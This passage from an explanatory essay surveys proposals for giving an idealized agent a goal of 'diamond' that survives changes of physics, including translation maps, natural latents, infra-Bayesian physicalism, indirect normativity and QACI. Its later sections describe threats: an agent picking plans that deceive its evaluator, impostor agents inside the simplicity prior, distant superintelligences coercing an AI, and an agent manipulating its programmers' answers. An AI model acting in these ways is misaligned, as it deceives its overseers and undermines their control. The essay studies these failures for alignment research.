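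The method already handles part of the tray example. Suppose the programmer wrote a utility function for the program that stores the number of filled slots, and the agent switches to the program that stores the number of empty ones. The map that subtracts the stored number from 4 reproduces every prediction, so its total cost is 0. The map that leaves the number unchanged predicts that "add" will move it in the wrong direction, so its cost is infinite. The programmer doesn't need to read the second program, because the old model records which button adds diamonds.

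In code, the translation would look like this:

```
def translated_utility(state, model):
    phi, phi_back = best_maps(model, OLD_MODEL)
    return sum(phi[old, state] * old_utility(old)
               for old in OLD_MODEL.states)
```

De Blanc imagined an agent with many possible ontologies and a translation for each, prepared before the agent is turned on. Utilities under quantum hypotheses would then depend on what the agent does. AIXI-atomic ignored those hypotheses because they received a constant score.

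### Four squares that turn out to be five

His test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which means starting from random numbers and making small changes for as long as they help. Different runs got stuck at different answers. The best of ten gave this φ:

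| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends match the ends, and the new middle square is about half old square 2 and half old square 3. (The corridor looks the same from both ends, so the small difference between the halves probably comes from the hill climbing.)

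For example, an agent on the middle of the five new squares steps right and arrives at new square 4. In the old model, the middle square becomes old square 2, with probability 0.503, or old square 3, so the step leads to old square 3 or 4. The return map sends old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715, and old square 4 always to new square 5. The translation therefore gives the correct result a probability of 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36, which is an error of about 1.5 bits. No map can bring all such errors to zero, because four squares can't distinguish five positions.

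De Blanc observed that translating a state and then back nearly recovers the original. This holds at the two end squares, but the agent returns to its starting square with probability 0.715 from squares 2 and 4, and only 0.276 from the middle square. A blind guess among the five squares would be right with probability 0.2.

For the goal of standing at the right end, none of this matters. The translated utility is 1 on the new right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what anyone would want. De Blanc worked out only this goal, but his map gives the answer for any other. Each row of the table is the translated utility for a goal of standing on that old square:

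| Goal in the old corridor | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second square from the left | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Third square from the left | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

With the goal "second square from the left", the agent still goes to the second square if it can, but it now also gets about half credit for standing in the middle. It would choose the middle square over a coin toss between squares 2 and 4, because the middle is worth 0.503 and the coin toss 0.5.

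The half is a by-product of fitting the two models together, and the agent treats it as the value of the middle square. It looks like the probability that the middle square is the one the agent wants, but the agent has nothing left to find out. It knows that the corridor has five squares and which one it is standing on.

The last row shows a stranger result: a programmer asks for the third square from the left, and the agent walks to the fourth. In a corridor of four squares, the third from the left is also the second from the right, so the old model couldn't record which description the programmer meant. With five squares, the two descriptions refer to different squares. The map follows the one that counts from the nearer end, in this case the right, so the agent's choice would be correct if the programmer had been counting from the right.

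In a corridor, half credit does little harm, since the agent can stand on only one square and full credit is available. Partial credit does more harm with diamond, because the agent can make up for lower credit per unit by producing more units. Suppose a translation gave full credit to diamond and 0.503 to another form of carbon that the agent could produce three times as fast. The agent would earn 1.509 from the other form in the time it took to earn 1 from diamond, so it would make no diamond.

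De Blanc called his method ad hoc and meant it only to open the subject. It covers only models with finitely many states, and the search is too slow for large ones. The slowness doesn't count against it here, because a hypercomputer could try every map to any precision we like. But de Blanc also didn't know how to handle a continuous model, two models whose time steps differ in length, or an agent that gets new sensors, and these open questions do count against the method. Any switch from atoms to quantum fields is likely to raise at least the first two.

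Another weakness is that the total leaves out the old utility function and counts every state equally, whether or not it contains diamond. In a model of a whole universe, the map with the lowest total might translate diamond badly because that improved the fit for interstellar gas. De Blanc did not prove that the map with the lowest total is the right one, and the corridor has too few states to test this.

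### A language in which objects can be found

Arbital's alternative to translation is to have the agent write all its hypotheses in a language that lets a program search them for objects. AIXI-atomic was a crude version of this. A better language would allow any physics but require the structure of each hypothesis to be explicit.

One candidate is the dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows that show which of them influence which at the next step. Hibbard's guessing game had this form, with arrows from *r* and *v* to *s*. A goal can refer to causes in such a network, such as whatever causes a picture of a diamond, whereas an arbitrary program has no marked causes. Arbital describes a richer language, with objects, causal relations, and categories arranged by similarity. The hope is that the simplest successful hypothesis in that language would already have a category for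 diamond, say number 803,844 in a list that the programmer's code can read.

The code would still have to pick out the right category. Arbital suggests searching by structure. The code would look for a thing *W* made of six smaller things *X* close to six things *Y* and six things *Z*, where each *W* shares some of its *X*s with four other *W*s arranged in a tetrahedron. With electrons as *X*, protons as *Y* and neutrons as *Z*, this describes carbon in diamond. Because the description doesn't define electrons or protons, the program could repeat the search whenever the model changed. For this to work, the programmer has to know the language well enough to guess how it would represent carbon.

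#### How the world can still hide

A language that can express every computable world can also express a computer. For example, a dynamic Bayesian network with one variable for each bit of memory can imitate any machine of limited size. The agent may then conclude that its world is simulated, as AIXI-atomic did.

Suppose the shortest network that represents the world directly takes 60,000 bits. In another language, the same world takes 15,000 bits, and a network that acts as a computer for that language takes 20,000. The simulated version therefore takes 35,000 bits in total, 25,000 fewer than the direct one, so a simplicity prior gives it 2²⁵⁰⁰⁰ times the weight. In general, the prior favors a simulation whenever the direct description is longer than the best description in another language plus the description of a computer to run it.

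The search for diamond then goes through the parts of a computer. If the computer's memory is a square grid in which each cell influences its four neighbours, a search for things joined to four others of the same kind would find "diamond" throughout it, and the amount would stay the same whatever the agent did.

The way to avoid this is to choose a language in which the true laws of physics are short. A physicist could make a good guess, and the guess would not have to be perfect, since the simulated version must also include a description of the computer. In the example, the language could make the true laws almost 20,000 bits longer than necessary before the simulated version became the shorter one. This improves on AIXI-atomic if future discoveries are small. But the programmer would be relying on a fact about undiscovered physics, and no one has shown that any particular language is good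 enough.

#### Several levels at once

People describe the world at several levels. An engineer thinks about wings when designing an aeroplane, atoms when choosing an alloy, and nuclei when building a reactor, and knows that these are descriptions of the same world. Arbital calls this a multi-level map. If the goal is attached to the level of atoms, a discovery about nuclei adds a level underneath. The agent then only has to learn how the two levels connect, and the level that describes diamond might not change at all.

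When Yudkowsky wrote the page, he knew of no proposal for doing probability theory with such maps, even with infinite computing power. He suggested starting with two levels and having the agent work out only part of the lower one. He expected a realistic agent to need these maps long before it discovered new physics, because it would keep finding more efficient ways to represent the diamonds it already knew about.

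Unlimited computing power may make things worse. People use several levels of description because they can't calculate an aeroplane's behaviour atom by atom. An agent with a hypercomputer wouldn't have that limit, and a hypothesis that describes only the lowest level is probably shorter than one that also describes wings and alloys. AIXI's simplicity prior would favour the shorter hypothesis, so the programmer would have to require the upper levels.

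### Concepts that survive any change of theory

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked which concepts are sure to have a translation in whatever model comes next. Their answer is about latent variables, the quantities in a model that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a die.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, *X₁* and *X₂*. Each has a latent variable that fully explains the connection between the two, so that once you know the latent variable, you can learn nothing more about *X₂* from *X₁*. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. They proved that Alice can be certain her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy, meaning that it can be worked out from *X₁* alone and also from *X₂* alone. A variable that meets both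 conditions is a natural latent.

Suppose a jeweller receives stones that are all either diamond or cubic zirconia, cuts each one into two chips, and measures the density of both. Alice's latent variable is the material. It meets the redundancy condition because the two materials differ so much in density that either chip's reading identifies the material. It meets the mediation condition if the measurement errors on the two chips are unrelated. Bob may think in terms of nuclei, or of something no physicist has yet imagined. But he also has to explain why the two chips always agree, and whatever he uses to explain this must determine which material the stone is.

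No weaker condition is enough. Bob can use *X₁* itself as the latent variable, because once *X₁* is known, it gives no further information about *X₂*. If Alice's variable must still be a function of Bob's, then *X₁* alone must determine it. By the same argument, *X₂* alone must determine it too.

If the theorem's conditions hold only approximately, so does its conclusion. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree, and knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the result of the first. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias can work out Carol's result with an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

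Wentworth and Lorell also apply this to scientific theories. If an old theory was right about two parts of the world, and a new theory explains everything that connects them, a natural latent over those parts will carry over. Nuclear physics didn't change anybody's predictions about the density of gemstones, so it meets these conditions. This is the closest result so far to a proof that a concept like "diamond" can survive a change of physics.

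It doesn't supply a utility function. Natural latents don't always exist, and an exact one exists only if the two observables share some value and are otherwise unrelated. Where one exists, somebody still has to identify it as the one we call diamond, and Wentworth and Lorell leave that to the agents who want to communicate. In the jeweller's case, a hypercomputer could then do the translation. It would take a state of Bob's model, calculate the densities it implies for the two chips, and read off the material.

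But this relies on Alice and Bob already agreeing about which two things they are observing. AIXI's hypotheses all share the same percepts, but they need not share anything else. A natural latent over camera frames and scale readings could identify the material of a stone in the laboratory, but it would give no information about carbon in a distant galaxy that never sends back a signal.

The approximate version is also weak when a strong optimizer relies on it, because the error is averaged over what the models predict will happen. If the old and new meanings of diamond differ only in situations with a total probability of one in a million, a yes-or-no variable adds at most a millionth of a bit to the average. An agent that searches through every plan can still choose one that leads to such a situation, and a universe full of diamond is far from anything that either model predicted.

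Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is similar to natural latents in its goals and methods, according to *Condensation* (2025). *Condensation and Relevance* explains that both theories start with agents who agree about a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and try to show that these agents will also share many abstract concepts. For the diamond task, such a result would again show that a translation exists, but the programmer would still have to choose the concept.

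### Putting the value on computations

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel give a more radical answer in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021). They define value in terms of the computations that the universe carries out, so the goal never refers to the states of the world model. The agent can replace atoms with fields in its model, and fields with something else, but the list of possible programs stays the same.

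The theory treats uncertainty differently from AIXI. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explained that the agent holds a set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst case, as though an adversary picked the distribution. If one plan yields an expected 3 or 5 carats depending on the distribution, and another yields 1 or 10, the agent takes the first.

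Each hypothesis describes the physical world in its own terms and includes a belief about how that world depends on the outputs of programs. The bridge transform, a mathematical operation, then determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical facts would have been different had the program's output been different. For example, someone who counts out seven rows of nine coins makes the universe compute 7 × 9.

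For example, suppose a lamp comes on with probability 0.9 if a certain program outputs 1 and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0, and the agent has no idea which output is correct. The two probabilities differ by 0.7, so by one of Kosoy and Appel's results, the probability that the universe is not running the program is at most 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the two probabilities were equal, the limit would be 1, and the program might not be running.

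The agent needs a set of distributions because, if it were already certain of the program's output, it couldn't ask what would have happened had the output been different. The question of whether the universe runs the program would then be meaningless.

#### A definition of diamond

In Kosoy and Appel's discussion of the diamond maximizer, the programmer first chooses a theory of physics in which diamond has a clear definition. This could be classical physics, with diamond defined by its bulk properties, or simple quantum mechanics, with diamond defined by its molecular structure. They hold that there is "no single 'right' choice" between these. The programmer then writes a program that simulates the chosen theory and another that counts the diamond in a simulated history. A history counts as real if the universe is running the computation that simulates it. The agent tries to ensure that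 a history with a lot of diamond is real.

Their most relevant theorem is about changes of ontology. It compares a detailed model, such as one of atoms, with a coarser model that agrees with it, such as one of everyday objects. If the coarse model implies that the universe is definitely running some program, the detailed model implies it too. An agent that switches to a more detailed model therefore stays sure of any computation it was already sure the universe was running. The proofs assume that the two models are consistent with each other and that the numbers of states, programs and steps are finite.

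This comes closer than anything else here to a diamond utility function, and it doesn't require finding atoms in an opaque program, but it is still a sketch. Kosoy and Appel work out a similar definition for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow fixed rules, and say the same method should work for physics. They leave open what to do if the chosen theory involves chance, as quantum mechanics does in its usual form.

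The consistency requirement is also demanding. Nuclear physics contradicted parts of the physics of 1900 as well as adding detail to it. If the chosen theory is slightly wrong about how crystals behave, the universe may not be running a simulation of it anywhere. Kosoy and Appel propose leaving gaps in the theory so that it makes no prediction where it might be wrong, but the programmer would then have to guess which parts of today's physics will turn out to be false.

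The definition also creates a more basic difficulty. If a history is real whenever something carries out the right computation, a computer that simulates a universe packed with diamond makes that history real. The agent could build such a computer instead of making physical diamond. It might not need to build one, since an agent that plans by simulating the future may run the same computation every time it simulates a successful outcome. Kosoy and Appel accept this way of thinking about minds, and hold that an agent that runs simulations of itself should expect to experience them. But it fails for the diamond task, which requires physical diamond.

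#### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal more computation. The agent therefore can't prefer that the universe run fewer programs, and it always ranks the destruction of everything as the worst outcome. Kosoy and Appel called this the monotonicity principle and found it odd, since people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. This isn't a problem for a diamond maximizer, which never wants less diamond.

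*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction with a new bridge transform that can also rule programs out. Under the original transform, an agent that narrows down its beliefs never has to consider new possibilities about which programs are running. The post gives a counterexample showing that this doesn't always hold under the new one. Kosoy and Appel had warned that a change of this kind would also invalidate the theorem about finer descriptions, so a diamond maximizer would probably do better with the original transform. According to the post, the biggest remaining gap is that nobody has shown how such agents would learn.

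### Does carbon-14 count?

Every method so far assumes there is a right translation to find. Carbon-14 puts that in doubt. It has six protons, like all carbon, but eight neutrons instead of the six in ordinary carbon-12. It is heavier but forms the same bonds. A programmer in 1900, who had never heard of neutrons, could not have said whether the machine should count it.

Arbital's definition allows nuclei with any number of neutrons, so it covers every isotope of carbon. Its structural description requires six of each kind of particle, which excludes every isotope except carbon-12. Carbon-13, which makes up about 1.1% of natural carbon, would therefore not count. Under that description, an atom counts only if it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12, which is true of about 0.989⁵, or 95%, of the atoms inside a natural diamond. An agent that followed it would have a reason to sort its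 carbon by isotope before pressing it into diamond, even though the two descriptions are equivalent for most purposes.

De Blanc's method would have to translate carbon-14 into the chemistry of 1900 as part carbon and part nitrogen. In that chemistry, an atom that weighs 12 units and reacts like carbon is carbon, and one that weighs 14 is nitrogen. A carbon-14 atom reacts like carbon but weighs as much as nitrogen. If φ translates it entirely as carbon, the old model gives its weight a probability of zero, and the mismatch that the method minimizes is infinite. If φ translates it entirely as nitrogen, the same happens with its chemical behavior.

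Let *w* be the share that goes to carbon. If the model includes *a* chemical tests and *b* weighings, and we leave the return map out of the calculation, the cost is

$$a\log_2\frac{1}{w}+b\log_2\frac{1}{1-w}$$

which is lowest at *w* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). With one test of each kind, carbon-14 gets half credit. With three chemical tests and one weighing it gets 0.75, and with nine it gets 0.9. The value of carbon-14 would depend on how many chemical experiments the agent happened to be able to do, which has nothing to do with what the programmer wanted.

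No better formula could remove this problem, because the old goal doesn't specify whether weight or chemistry matters when the two differ. They had always gone together, just as "third from the left" and "second from the right" did in the shorter corridor, so somebody now has to choose between them. Yudkowsky compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. We can know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about it. He concluded that rebinding can involve a value judgement, and he preferred an agent that asks its programmers about such cases to one that averages over the possible answers.

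He also suggested separating this from the formal part of the problem, which would remain even if carbon-12 were the only isotope. AIXI-atomic fails at the formal part. That part has one right answer whatever one's values are, because a rule that failed to recognize ordinary carbon after the discovery of nuclei would be a bad rule.

Either answer about carbon-14 would do for the diamond task, since people would recognize a universe full of carbon-12 diamond as diamond with or without the heavier isotopes. The agent would have little use for carbon-14 anyway, because half of any supply decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, and each atom that decays leaves its four neighbours bonded to only three carbon atoms each.

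Other borderline cases could matter far more. If a rebinding rule gives generous credit to something easier to make than diamond, the maximizer will make that instead, however well the rule handles diamond itself.

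## Letting a simulated person decide what counts as diamond

A hypercomputer could simulate a chemist and make a copy to find the carbon in each of AIXI's hypotheses, which are too many for real chemists to read. The copies could also decide whether carbon-14 counts. The programmer would then have to define a person instead of diamond. People are far more complicated than diamond, but a good enough recording of someone might define that person without anybody understanding how they work.

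### Christiano's formalization

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI a procedure that settles what is valuable, instead of a description of it. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned this idea into a precise goal. He did not consider it an adequate way to control AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

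The procedure starts by picking out a person with data. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book on the subject, describes the person as the simplest system that would match high-resolution data about a real human. If *D* is the data, that is

$$H=\arg\min_{q}\{\ell(q)\,:\,q\ \text{reproduces}\ D\}$$

The programmer can use *H* without looking inside it, even if it is as opaque as any of AIXI's hypotheses. If the data include what the volunteer saw on a screen and what they typed, the programmer knows the format of both, so the computer can show *H* a new question and read the typed reply.

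Finding a simulation of the volunteer by looking for the shortest program that reproduces their typing takes a great deal of data. A program can reproduce any *n* bits just by containing them, so the shortest program is never much longer than *n* bits. Someone who types 200 bits of information a minute, eight hours a day, produces about 35 million bits in a year. A brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so the keystrokes can determine only a tiny part of what distinguishes one brain from another. The shortest program might type the same words as the volunteer for that year and then answer new questions differently. Adding brain scans to the data would narrow down the possible programs.

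Next, the simulated person gets a simulated computer with no limits on speed or memory. This is the easiest part to define. Christiano wrote in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, his LessWrong post about the proposal, that either a Turing machine with an input tape or a version of Python with unlimited memory would do. The person could use it to create a pleasant place to live, copies of themselves to work with, and simulations of whole worlds.

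Finally, the person, or whatever community they have set up by then, outputs a single number, and the AI tries to make that number as high as possible. This is strange because the calculation takes no input, so the result is mathematically fixed before the AI does anything. The AI can affect it only if the simulated people also simulate the AI and base their number on what it does. Suppose they output 0.9 if the AI makes diamond and 0.1 if it doesn't. An AI that knows they are running its own program will make diamond, because its simulated copy will make the same choice.

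AIXI would instead treat the number as a constant and have no preference between actions, just as AIXI-atomic had none in quantum universes. To use Christiano's number, an agent would need a rule for making decisions when others can predict them, one of the problems the simplified task was meant to remove. It would also have to predict people who have a bigger computer than its own. Christiano hoped that an AI could reason about their answer as he and his readers were doing, without running the whole calculation.

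### Asking about one hypothesis at a time

Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, also gives a definition that takes an input. In that version, *U*(*w*) is how good he would judge the world *w* to be after idealized reflection. This suits AIXI better, and for diamond it might look like this:

```
def diamond_in(record):
    chemist = shortest_program(matching=RECORDING)
    return chemist.reply(QUESTION, record, COMPUTER)
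```

Here `record` is everything a hypothesis would store in memory if the agent followed a certain plan, and `QUESTION` asks how much diamond the record describes. For the tray program that stores the number of empty slots, the chemist would subtract that number from 4. They would reject the contrived mappings used to find diamond in a rock. If a hypothesis described our world as a simulation on an enormous computer, they could count the simulated carbon.

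The chemist can be fooled, just as the camera can, because the agent compares all possible plans and the chemist judges each one from a record. Some plans would have the factories produce something that misleads anyone who studies the record, such as a very persuasive false argument addressed to the chemist. If the best honest plan makes 10⁵⁰ atoms of diamond and a misleading one gets the chemist to type 10⁶⁰, the agent picks the misleading one.

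A commenter on Christiano's post thought the simulated program should "take no input, and output its result blindly". The chemist could follow this advice by writing the code for `diamond_in` before seeing any plans. They could still read every hypothesis first, since the list of hypotheses doesn't depend on what the agent does. No plan could then influence the chemist. But their code would have to be right about every record in advance, and the agent would find any mistake that let it score higher than it could by making diamond.

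### Questions and answers in the real world

Tamsin Leake, of the research organization Orthogonal, takes the person from the world instead of from a recording. In question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), a person receives a question as a computer file, works on it for a while and saves an answer as another file. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the first file had contained a different question.

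To calculate this, the program has to find the file in every world the AI considers possible. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* does this with a function called a carver, which splits a world into the file and everything else, and can put another file in the same place. The program then works out what happens next and extracts the new answer.

A long random file, like a long sensor record, is almost unique apart from deliberate copies. A carver that allowed every possible decoding would still find the file everywhere, but the programmer could limit this by giving simpler decodings more weight, because a decoding that turns 1,000 unrelated bits into the file is itself about 1,000 bits long.

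Leake, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, also changes what the person's answer is for. It supplies a function that scores actions, not worlds, and the AI picks the action with the highest average score:

$$S(a)=\sum_h P(h)\,s_h(a)$$

Here *P*(*h*) is the probability of hypothesis *h*, and *sₕ* is the scoring function that the person would supply if *h* were true. The AI takes one action, such as a Linux command, and then halts. Leake expects this action to build and launch a better AI. The calculation ignores all input, so the AI can't tamper with the scores. The programmers have to seal the AI off so that it affects the world only through its chosen action.

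Under the rough sketch, the carver would return "garbage" in the immense majority of worlds, and the hope is that the remaining cases will outweigh the noise. Whether they do depends on how many actions the AI can choose from. Suppose the carver works in worlds with a total probability of 1%, where a good action scores 1 and a bad one 0. The other 99% is spread evenly over 10,000 worlds where the garbage gives each action a random score between 0 and 1. Averaging reduces the noise to typically about 0.003, so if the AI is choosing between one good action and one bad one, the difference of 0.01 is usually enough for it to pick the good one. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible actions, the luckiest one would gain about 0.11 from noise alone, roughly ten times what a good action gains from being good. The hope is more reasonable if most garbage is unreadable and the program can score it as zero.

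Orthogonal's researchers regard diamond maximization as harder than alignment, because diamond is hard to specify in a way that still works if the physics changes. They add that QACI would solve diamond maximization if the people answering the questions really wanted as much diamond as possible.

### What is still undefined

Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, write out the scheme in mathematical notation, with what they believe are "most critical details filled in". Someone who wanted to run either proposal on a hypercomputer and get diamond would still have to supply the following:

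| Needed | Indirect normativity | QACI |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Data detailed enough that the simplest match answers new questions as the person would | A real question file, and a carver that finds it reliably in other worlds |
| The possible worlds | A programming language and limits on the programs | A set of worlds, their probabilities and the AI's place in each |
| An ending | A rule for calculations that never stop | A rule for worlds where no answer appears |
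| The link to action | A decision rule for a number without input, or protection from misleading plans | A way for the person to score a single action by all the diamond it leads to |
| Diamond | The wording of the question, with guidance on unusual cases | The same |

Some of these problems only take work to solve. For example, Christiano worried that the person might accidentally hang the computer with an endless loop, but this is easy to handle here. He noted that limiting each calculation to a million years would prevent the hang. He didn't want a permanent limit, because the person might eventually need longer calculations, but a very high limit would probably be enough for counting diamond.

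The first and fourth rows are more serious, because the task requires some reason to think that the code ends up with diamond. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano formalized handing the problem to simulated people, not the solution they are supposed to find. The diamond task allows formalizing only the handoff, as long as the code does hand the problem to them and they can solve it.

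### Hypotheses that contain agents with aims

The search for the shortest program that matches the recording could also find something that only imitates the chemist. Mark Xu makes the general argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which is about the simplicity prior that AIXI uses. Very short programs can simulate whole universes, and some of those universes will contain intelligent beings. If the beings realize that someone outside may use their program to make predictions, they have a reason to influence those predictions. They could reproduce the chemist's recording perfectly and then answer the real question in whatever way serves their own aims.

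It may seem that such a program must be longer than an honest one, but it could be shorter. Suppose the honest program needs 300 bits for the laws of physics and 400 bits to say where in the universe the recording is. The other program needs 300 bits for its own laws and 50 for the place where its inhabitants write their output. They don't bother with most recordings, only with those that somebody will use for an important decision. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ of these, picking out the right one takes another 100 bits. The total is 450 bits against 700, so the program with the impostors has 2²⁵⁰ times the weight. (Both programs also need the details of the recording that no law determines, which this comparison leaves out.)

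Critics doubt that such programs make up most of the prior. The inhabitants of a simulated universe can't see which part of it the program prints, so they may have to guess. If there are 1,000 equally likely places, controlling the right one takes about 10 more bits. The extra bits alone would not change the result above, but the other numbers are guesses too. A reply in the discussion of *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* describes a hypothetical civilization that lasts long enough to discover that its physics is a Turing machine with 22 states, and could then work out what someone outside would probably read.

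*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different doubt. The full prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable program can't use it or simulate anyone who does, at least in the strict sense. The finite version has a similar limit, since a hypothesis that must finish within time *t* can't simulate a machine that runs 2ˡ such hypotheses. But the beings might not need an exact simulation, since people reason about AIXI without running it.

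QACI faces a related problem because it refers to a person in the AI's surroundings. *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes what Yudkowsky calls Christiano's hack. A distant superintelligence simulates many copies of an AI, so the AI can't tell whether it is the original. If there are 999 copies, the AI should be 99.9% confident that it is in a simulation. The superintelligence controls everything in those simulations, including who answers the question file. It could put in someone whose scores favour its own plans, and so gain control of a large part of the universe just by running the simulations.

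According to *Probable environment hacking*, this works by default under three conditions. The AI has to reason about what causes its percepts, its goal has to depend on its beliefs about its surroundings, and it has to expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens here and to choose as though their decisions could influence its predictions about them. The superintelligence might not even have to run the copies, as long as the AI expects it to.

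Suggested safeguards include keeping the AI from thinking about distant superintelligences and setting off an alarm if it starts to. Neither is easy to add to AIXI, which considers every program. The simplified task has no other agents in the real universe, but the agent's hypotheses can still include them.

### A person with too much time

Commenters on Christiano's post also worried about what would happen to the person. Someone shut in a box for years to answer one question might become resentful or mentally ill and give a wrong answer out of spite. With unlimited computing power, they might create an attractive companion and put off the work forever. Christiano replied that they would probably start by making themselves comfortable and creating colleagues. He admitted that their values could change in other ways. For example, they would realize from having an infinitely powerful computer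 that they were in a hypothetical situation, and might then care more about hypothetical people. He later worried that people so unlike real ones could reach bad conclusions, and proposed a definition based on people in the real world.

Counting diamond demands much less of a person than deciding the future of humanity. The programmer could give each copy of the chemist one week to study one hypothesis, so that no copy has time to change much. A week may be too short to understand a difficult program, though. A vote among copies also wouldn't correct a mistake that all of them make, so a group of different chemists would be better.

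The simulated person might also refuse to cooperate. A chemist who realized that their answers would be used to turn the universe, including everyone they knew, into diamond would have a strong reason to lie. Christiano's scheme relies on the person caring about what happens to the world, which is a disadvantage when the goal is to make diamond regardless of what else is destroyed. The programmer would have to find someone who wanted that outcome, or hide the purpose of the questions from someone with an unlimited computer.

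### Asking the programmers

A simpler design would have the agent ask its real programmers whenever it isn't sure what counts as diamond. They could answer the question about carbon-14 in a minute. But they can't read every hypothesis, so the agent would have to find the unclear cases itself and describe them in terms people understand.

The agent might also have a reason to influence the answer. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines agents that learn their values by asking, and can steer the result by choosing when to ask, how to word the question or whom to ask. Suppose an agent could make either one tonne of diamond or three tonnes of graphite, and isn't sure whether graphite counts as diamond. If it scores each outcome by the goal it will have after the answer, a "no" is worth 1 and a "yes" is worth 3, so it would benefit from getting a "yes", for example by asking a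 tired programmer a leading question.

Armstrong also presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids this. One way to make an agent indifferent is to subtract whatever it would gain from the change of goal. Here that means subtracting 2 after a "yes", which leaves 1 in either case. The agent then has no reason to prefer one answer, but it still has to know whose answer to follow.

That requires a definition of "programmer". If it means whoever types at a certain keyboard, the agent can build a machine to do the typing. If it means certain people, the agent has to find them in its world model, and Yudkowsky points out that this can fail in the same way as finding diamond. He suggests that programmers might be easier to find than most things, because they caused the agent's code to exist. But Christiano's hack exploits goals that refer to the causes of the agent's code or keystrokes.

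## Training an agent on diamonds instead of writing the goal

Every program so far needs either a definition of diamond or a person who can supply one. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner proposes a method that needs neither. Turner describes how a neural network might learn the concept of diamond from ordinary data, and how further training might then make it value diamonds. People seem to come to value things this way, and can love diamonds without knowing how many protons a carbon atom has.

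Turner wants an agent that makes a great many diamonds, but he doesn't mind if it also spends resources on other things, so it would not be a diamond maximizer. He thinks getting an agent to optimize only one quantity, such as diamond, is "extremely hard and anti-natural". If his proposal worked completely, it would show that training can make an agent care about real diamond without a definition of diamond. That would be a large step, but it would not complete the task that Yudkowsky and Soares set. He made up many of the details to have something concrete to discuss, and expected a lot of them to be wrong.

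### Learning the concept, then the motive

The agent starts as a large network that learns to predict images, text and other data, including more data about diamonds than usual. Turner expects the network to form a concept of diamond similar to ours because the concept is useful for prediction. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, first in simulation. Some of these people walk towards diamonds because they want them, so representing what they want also helps the network imitate them.

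Only then does reward come in. The robot gets a reward when it approaches a diamond, and after each batch of attempts an update rule changes the network's weights, θ. For a single action, the rule is roughly

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here π is the probability the network gives to action *a* in situation *s*, *r* is the reward, and η sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. The update moves them in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

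This might produce an agent that likes anything shiny. To prevent that, the trainers put other objects in the diamond's place and penalize the agent for approaching them. Suppose the network already has separate concepts for "diamond", "shiny" and "object", each with a weight that makes the robot more likely to approach. All three weights start at 0, which gives it an even chance of approaching anything. For one scene of each kind and a step size of 1, the average changes are:

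| Scene | Reward for approaching | "Diamond" | "Shiny" | "Object" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond | +1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| A white, shiny stone that isn't diamond | −1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| A chair | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Total | | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

(Each 0.25 is the one-in-two chance that the robot approaches, multiplied by a gradient of 0.5.)

Training on diamonds alone would have raised all three weights equally, but with the other scenes included, only the "diamond" weight rises. The method can separate two concepts only if some scene separates them, so if no scene includes cubic zirconia, the agent may learn to value it as well as diamond. Turner suggests looking inside the network to see which concepts are active, then designing scenes in which only "diamond" distinguishes what to approach from what to avoid.

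He calls a learned influence of this kind a shard. Each shard affects decisions only in some situations, and a trained agent has many of them. The early diamond shard is close to a reflex that makes the agent go to a nearby diamond. At this point the agent doesn't know anyone is training it, so it can't pretend to like diamonds to protect some other goal.

Training an agent on diamonds avoids having to define how pure a diamond must be or which arrangements of atoms count. The agent is drawn most to whatever activates its diamond concept most strongly, so it heads for typical diamonds. This may be enough to produce an agent that makes a lot of diamonds, and the carbon-14 question would matter little to it.

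### Why the agent need not want reward

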